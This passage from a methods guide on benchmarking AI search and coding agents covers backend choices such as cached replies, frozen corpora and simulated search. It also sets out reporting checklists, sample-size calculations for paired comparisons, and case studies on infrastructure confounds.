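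A web search agent would probably miss more often, because it writes its queries in free text, and even the same agent rarely repeats itself exactly. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent repeatedly on the same tasks, two runs first differed at a median of the fifth token, or the 56th at temperature zero. Two runs may therefore search for the same fact in different words, and a store that requires an exact match treats these as different requests.

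The harness needs a rule for queries with no stored reply, and every rule has a drawback. Returning an empty list or an error penalises whichever arm wrote the new query, which is usually the new agent. Returning the reply to the most similar stored query may omit what the agent was looking for. Calling the live API gives real results, but they date from later than the stored ones, and this option is unavailable if the API has closed.

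For a new comparison, it is fairest to start with an empty store and let both arms fill it during the same short window. The first arm to send a query gets a live reply, and the harness returns that same reply whenever either arm repeats the query. If a comparison uses an old store, the team should report the share of misses in each arm. If the shares are 3 and 24 percent, for example, the backend was not really fixed. Dropping the questions with misses doesn't solve this, because it mostly removes questions that needed many searches.

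### A frozen corpus behind a stable API

A frozen corpus has no misses of this kind, because its search engine can answer any query. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free API for searching two large collections of web pages. One has about 87 million popular English pages from 2022, over 800 times as many documents as BrowseComp-Plus. The other has more than 180 million pages from a crawl in December 2024. The retriever is a published neural model with fixed settings, so the same query should keep returning the same ranking. A second tool returns the stored text of any page in the collection, so an agent never opens a newer version of a page than the one it found. Researchers can install the whole system on their own machines in case the hosted version changes or closes.

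Ning and colleagues tested five research agents on 1,000 questions, first with each agent's usual commercial search service and then with the frozen corpus. The scores below are the percentage of key points from relevant pages that an agent's answer covered:

| Agent | Own search service | Frozen corpus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | +4.1 |
| Hugging Face DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | +2.2 |
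| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | +9.9 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | +1.0 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.6 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents generally kept their ranks. The best and worst did, but OpenDeepSearch went from a tie with Hugging Face DeepSearch to a 7.6-point lead. OpenDeepSearch may have been the better agent all along, held back by its usual search service, or the shared corpus may happen to suit the way it searches. Ning and colleagues didn't test both agents on the same commercial service, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

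The corpus also had an advantage over live search. The benchmark took its key points from pages that real users had clicked on, and it identified those pages through the same 2022 web collection. A live search engine might not include them. This may be why four of the five agents did better with the corpus, even though its documents were three years old.

Age matters much more for questions about recent events, which neither collection can answer. One alternative is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of websites. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on historical versions of websites, rejects it because agents get errors when they reach a page that nobody archived, and because the Archive limits the rate of requests, so large tests need special permission.

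### Simulated search results

The most controlled method replaces the web with invented facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind-ParaWorld, which has 1,608 questions in 19 subject areas about events that haven't happened. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gets more playing time from players under 21 who move between the two clubs in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. A language model made up the players, their transfers and their minutes on the pitch, and these facts determine the answer (Dortmund, by 1,830 minutes to 540).

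When the agent searches, another model, Qwen3-235B, writes a page of four results. If the query asks for a single fact on the list, at least one result contains it. A query for a single fact that isn't on the list returns related background, and one that combines several questions returns only vague commentary. No provider can change its index, no website can leak the answers, and a model can't have memorised them. The questions are answerable, since models scored between 67 and 91 percent when given all the facts directly.

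The price is that the simulator rewards one style of searching. A real search engine can often answer a combined question, because somebody has written an article comparing the two clubs. In Mind-ParaWorld, an agent that searches for such an article gets nothing useful. Instructions on how to word queries therefore had large and uneven effects:

| Model | No advice (%) | Short guide to wording queries (%) | Guide with worked examples (%) |
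|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 7.4 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

Tongyi trails by 8 points without advice, leads by 3 with the short guide and trails by 4 with the worked examples. An intervention that teaches an agent to ask for one fact at a time could appear very effective here but do little on Google. Chen, Shen and colleagues also have a stake in the ranking, because their team's agent, MindWatcher, came first among the models that had to search.

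A simulator's output can also change between runs. It keeps the facts constant but writes new text for each query, and its developer may update it. When Guo and colleagues varied the version and temperature of the model that imitated their APIs, one agent's score ranged from 73.2 to 77.3 percent. They ran each setting once, so chance may explain much of that range.

For most teams that want to repair a live-web comparison, the best choice is one live provider with interleaved arms and a shared store. This tests the agent on the kind of search its users will have, and the stored replies let others check what each arm received. A frozen corpus is better when the team expects to add agents over several months. Simulated results are suited to studying how an agent plans its searches, rather than how well it will perform for users.

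### What to hold equal and publish

Whichever method the team chooses, both arms need the same settings, and readers need to know what they were. The list should include:

- the exact search product, its API version and every setting, including defaults and any generated answers
- the number of results per search and the maximum length of each snippet
- the tool that opens pages, and how much of each page it returns
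- the blocklist, with its date
- the exact name of each model, the company that served it and its reasoning setting
- the number of questions each arm runs at once, and its rate limits
- time limits, retries and the rule for scoring errors
- the start and end time of every run
- the raw logs, with each query, the full reply and any error code.

DiscoBench's appendix is a good example of how to report the models. It gives the identifier used in each call and the reasoning level, and notes that only GLM-5.1 ran through OpenRouter. In long runs, a harness often deletes early messages to save space. Mind-ParaWorld solves this by keeping a shortened copy of the conversation for the model and a complete copy for diagnosing failures later.

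A team should also check its test environment before the main run. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, began a study of a coding agent by checking whether the official fixes passed the tests. Only 37 of the 129 passed, and the rest failed mainly because software was missing or incompatible. Repairs raised the number to 105, and Renor excluded the other 24 tasks. Without this check, dozens of tasks would have counted as failures in both arms whatever the agent did.

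### How many questions a rerun needs

Keeping the backend fixed doesn't make an agent's results repeatable. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, resets every application to the same state before each run. One agent's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs. Scores on a whole benchmark vary too. As mentioned earlier, they varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points in Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified.

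Comparing the arms question by question removes some of this noise. The useful information comes from the questions on which the arms disagree. Let d be the share of such questions, and δ the true difference in accuracy between the arms. The number of questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of size δ.

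Suppose the two arms get different results on 20 percent of questions, which is about how often Selvam and Ghosh's agent changed its result between Brave and Tavily. To detect a 5-point difference in score, the team needs 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 questions. The results would differ on about 124 of them, with the better arm correct on roughly 78 and the other arm correct on 46. If each arm answered a different set of questions and scored near 50 percent, the team would need about 1,570 questions per arm.

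With the same 20 percent disagreement, existing sets of questions have these limits:

| Set | Questions | Smallest difference detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selvam and Ghosh's Seal-Hard sample | 100 | 12.1 |
| GAIA validation | 165 | 9.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 4.3 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.5 |

GAIA's 165 public questions are therefore enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, which is larger than the 7-point gap that Soni and colleagues found between Brave and Tavily. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 310 questions if the two arms disagree on 10 percent of questions, and about 930 if they disagree on 30 percent.

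Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of questions. If all the disagreement comes from chance, running each question three times in each arm reduces the number of questions needed from 620 to about 210. On GAIA, three runs would lower the detectable difference from 9.5 points to 5.6. The improvement is smaller if the intervention really helps on some questions and hurts on others, because more runs don't remove that variation.

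Detecting a small gain takes many runs, even on a large benchmark. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 1-point gain on the 500 SWE-bench tasks takes 36 runs per arm, a 2-point gain takes nine, and a 5-point gain takes two. A team should therefore decide how small a gain it cares about before it pays for any runs.

### How pairing rescued an uneven study

Renor's study shows how pairing can help when the infrastructure is badly balanced. It tested whether a small coding agent solves more tasks if the harness reminds it of its last finding after deleting older messages. Renor ran 98 tasks on rented machines from three services, with 16 on Modal, 32 on Kaggle and 50 on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The tasks were unevenly allocated. In the first batch of 48, for example, all nine tasks from one software project went to Modal.

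Without the reminder, the agent solved 69 percent of the Modal tasks but 44 percent of the Kaggle tasks. If Renor had tested the reminder on Modal and the baseline on Kaggle, the reminder would have appeared to add 31 points. Renor instead ran each task with and without the reminder on the same service, so the service affected the task's difficulty equally in both arms. The comparison between the arms is therefore valid, although the study can't show which service is better.

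| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 (Modal and Kaggle) | 29 | 25 | +8.3 (−2.1 to +18.3) |
| Next 50 (AWS) | 18 | 23 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.7) |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 (−8.3 to +6.3) |

A team that stopped after 48 tasks might have adopted the reminder. Renor had already run the baseline twice on those tasks and had good reason not to trust the result. Nine tasks changed outcome between the two baseline runs, and the score moved by 6.3 points with no intervention. Any team can run the same check to estimate directly the noise that an intervention's effect has to exceed.

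Pairing removes a service's effect on both arms, but not an interaction between the service and the reminder. The reversal between the two batches is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03 in a simple exact test on the 13 tasks that only one arm solved). The reminder may work differently on the AWS machines or on those tasks, or the first result may have been lucky. Renor decided to add the second batch after seeing the first, and didn't plan a test of the difference between them.

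### Repeating the comparison on a second backend

A fair objection is that a comparison on a fixed backend may precisely measure the wrong thing. The corpus may suit one agent's way of searching, as may have happened with OpenDeepSearch. It may also be too old for the questions users ask, or the backend may lack the blocked pages and slow replies of the live web. All of these problems get worse as the backend is fixed more strictly.

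The best reply is to repeat both arms of the comparison on a second backend that differs from the first in the respect that worries the critic. For example, the second run could use a live provider instead of a frozen corpus, or keyword search instead of a neural retriever. Changing the backend can reverse a result, as it did in BrowseComp-Plus, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped places between retrievers.

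An older experiment shows how much a second backend can change the conclusion. *Evaluating Elements of Web-based Data Enrichment for Pseudo-Relevance Feedback Retrieval* (Breuer, Pest and Schaer, 2022) repeated a 2018 study that used web search results to train a program to rank newspaper articles. In the original study, training on full web pages scored 0.052 higher than training on snippets, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.

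Breuer and colleagues first collected new search results every second day for 12 days. The lists of links drifted steadily apart, but the average ranking scores barely moved. Judged by those scores alone, the backend hardly mattered. They then compared the gain from using full pages instead of snippets on two search engines. With Google and short queries, the gain was larger than in the original study on all four newspaper collections. With DuckDuckGo, it was smaller every time, and in one case full pages scored about 0.01 lower than snippets.

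Renor's study has a similar example. On Modal, the agent's private reasoning leaked into its output in 6 of 16 runs with the reminder and in none without it (p = 0.009). Renor wrote this down as a hypothesis before looking at the Kaggle runs with the reminder. On Kaggle, the leak occurred in 5 of 32 runs both with and without the reminder. Renor attributes the Modal difference to the software that served the model there, but both arms used that software, so it could explain the difference only if it interacted with the reminder. Chance is at least as likely, since the Modal comparison was one of 23 unplanned tests.

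Testing on two backends can show that a gain isn't specific to one of them, but showing that the gain is the same size on both takes far more data. If results with and without the intervention differ on 20 percent of questions on each backend, detecting a 5-point difference between the two gains takes about 1,250 questions, each run under both conditions on both backends. With 620 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points either way, so even if a team measures a 5-point gain on both backends, the intervention could still help twice as much on one as on the other.
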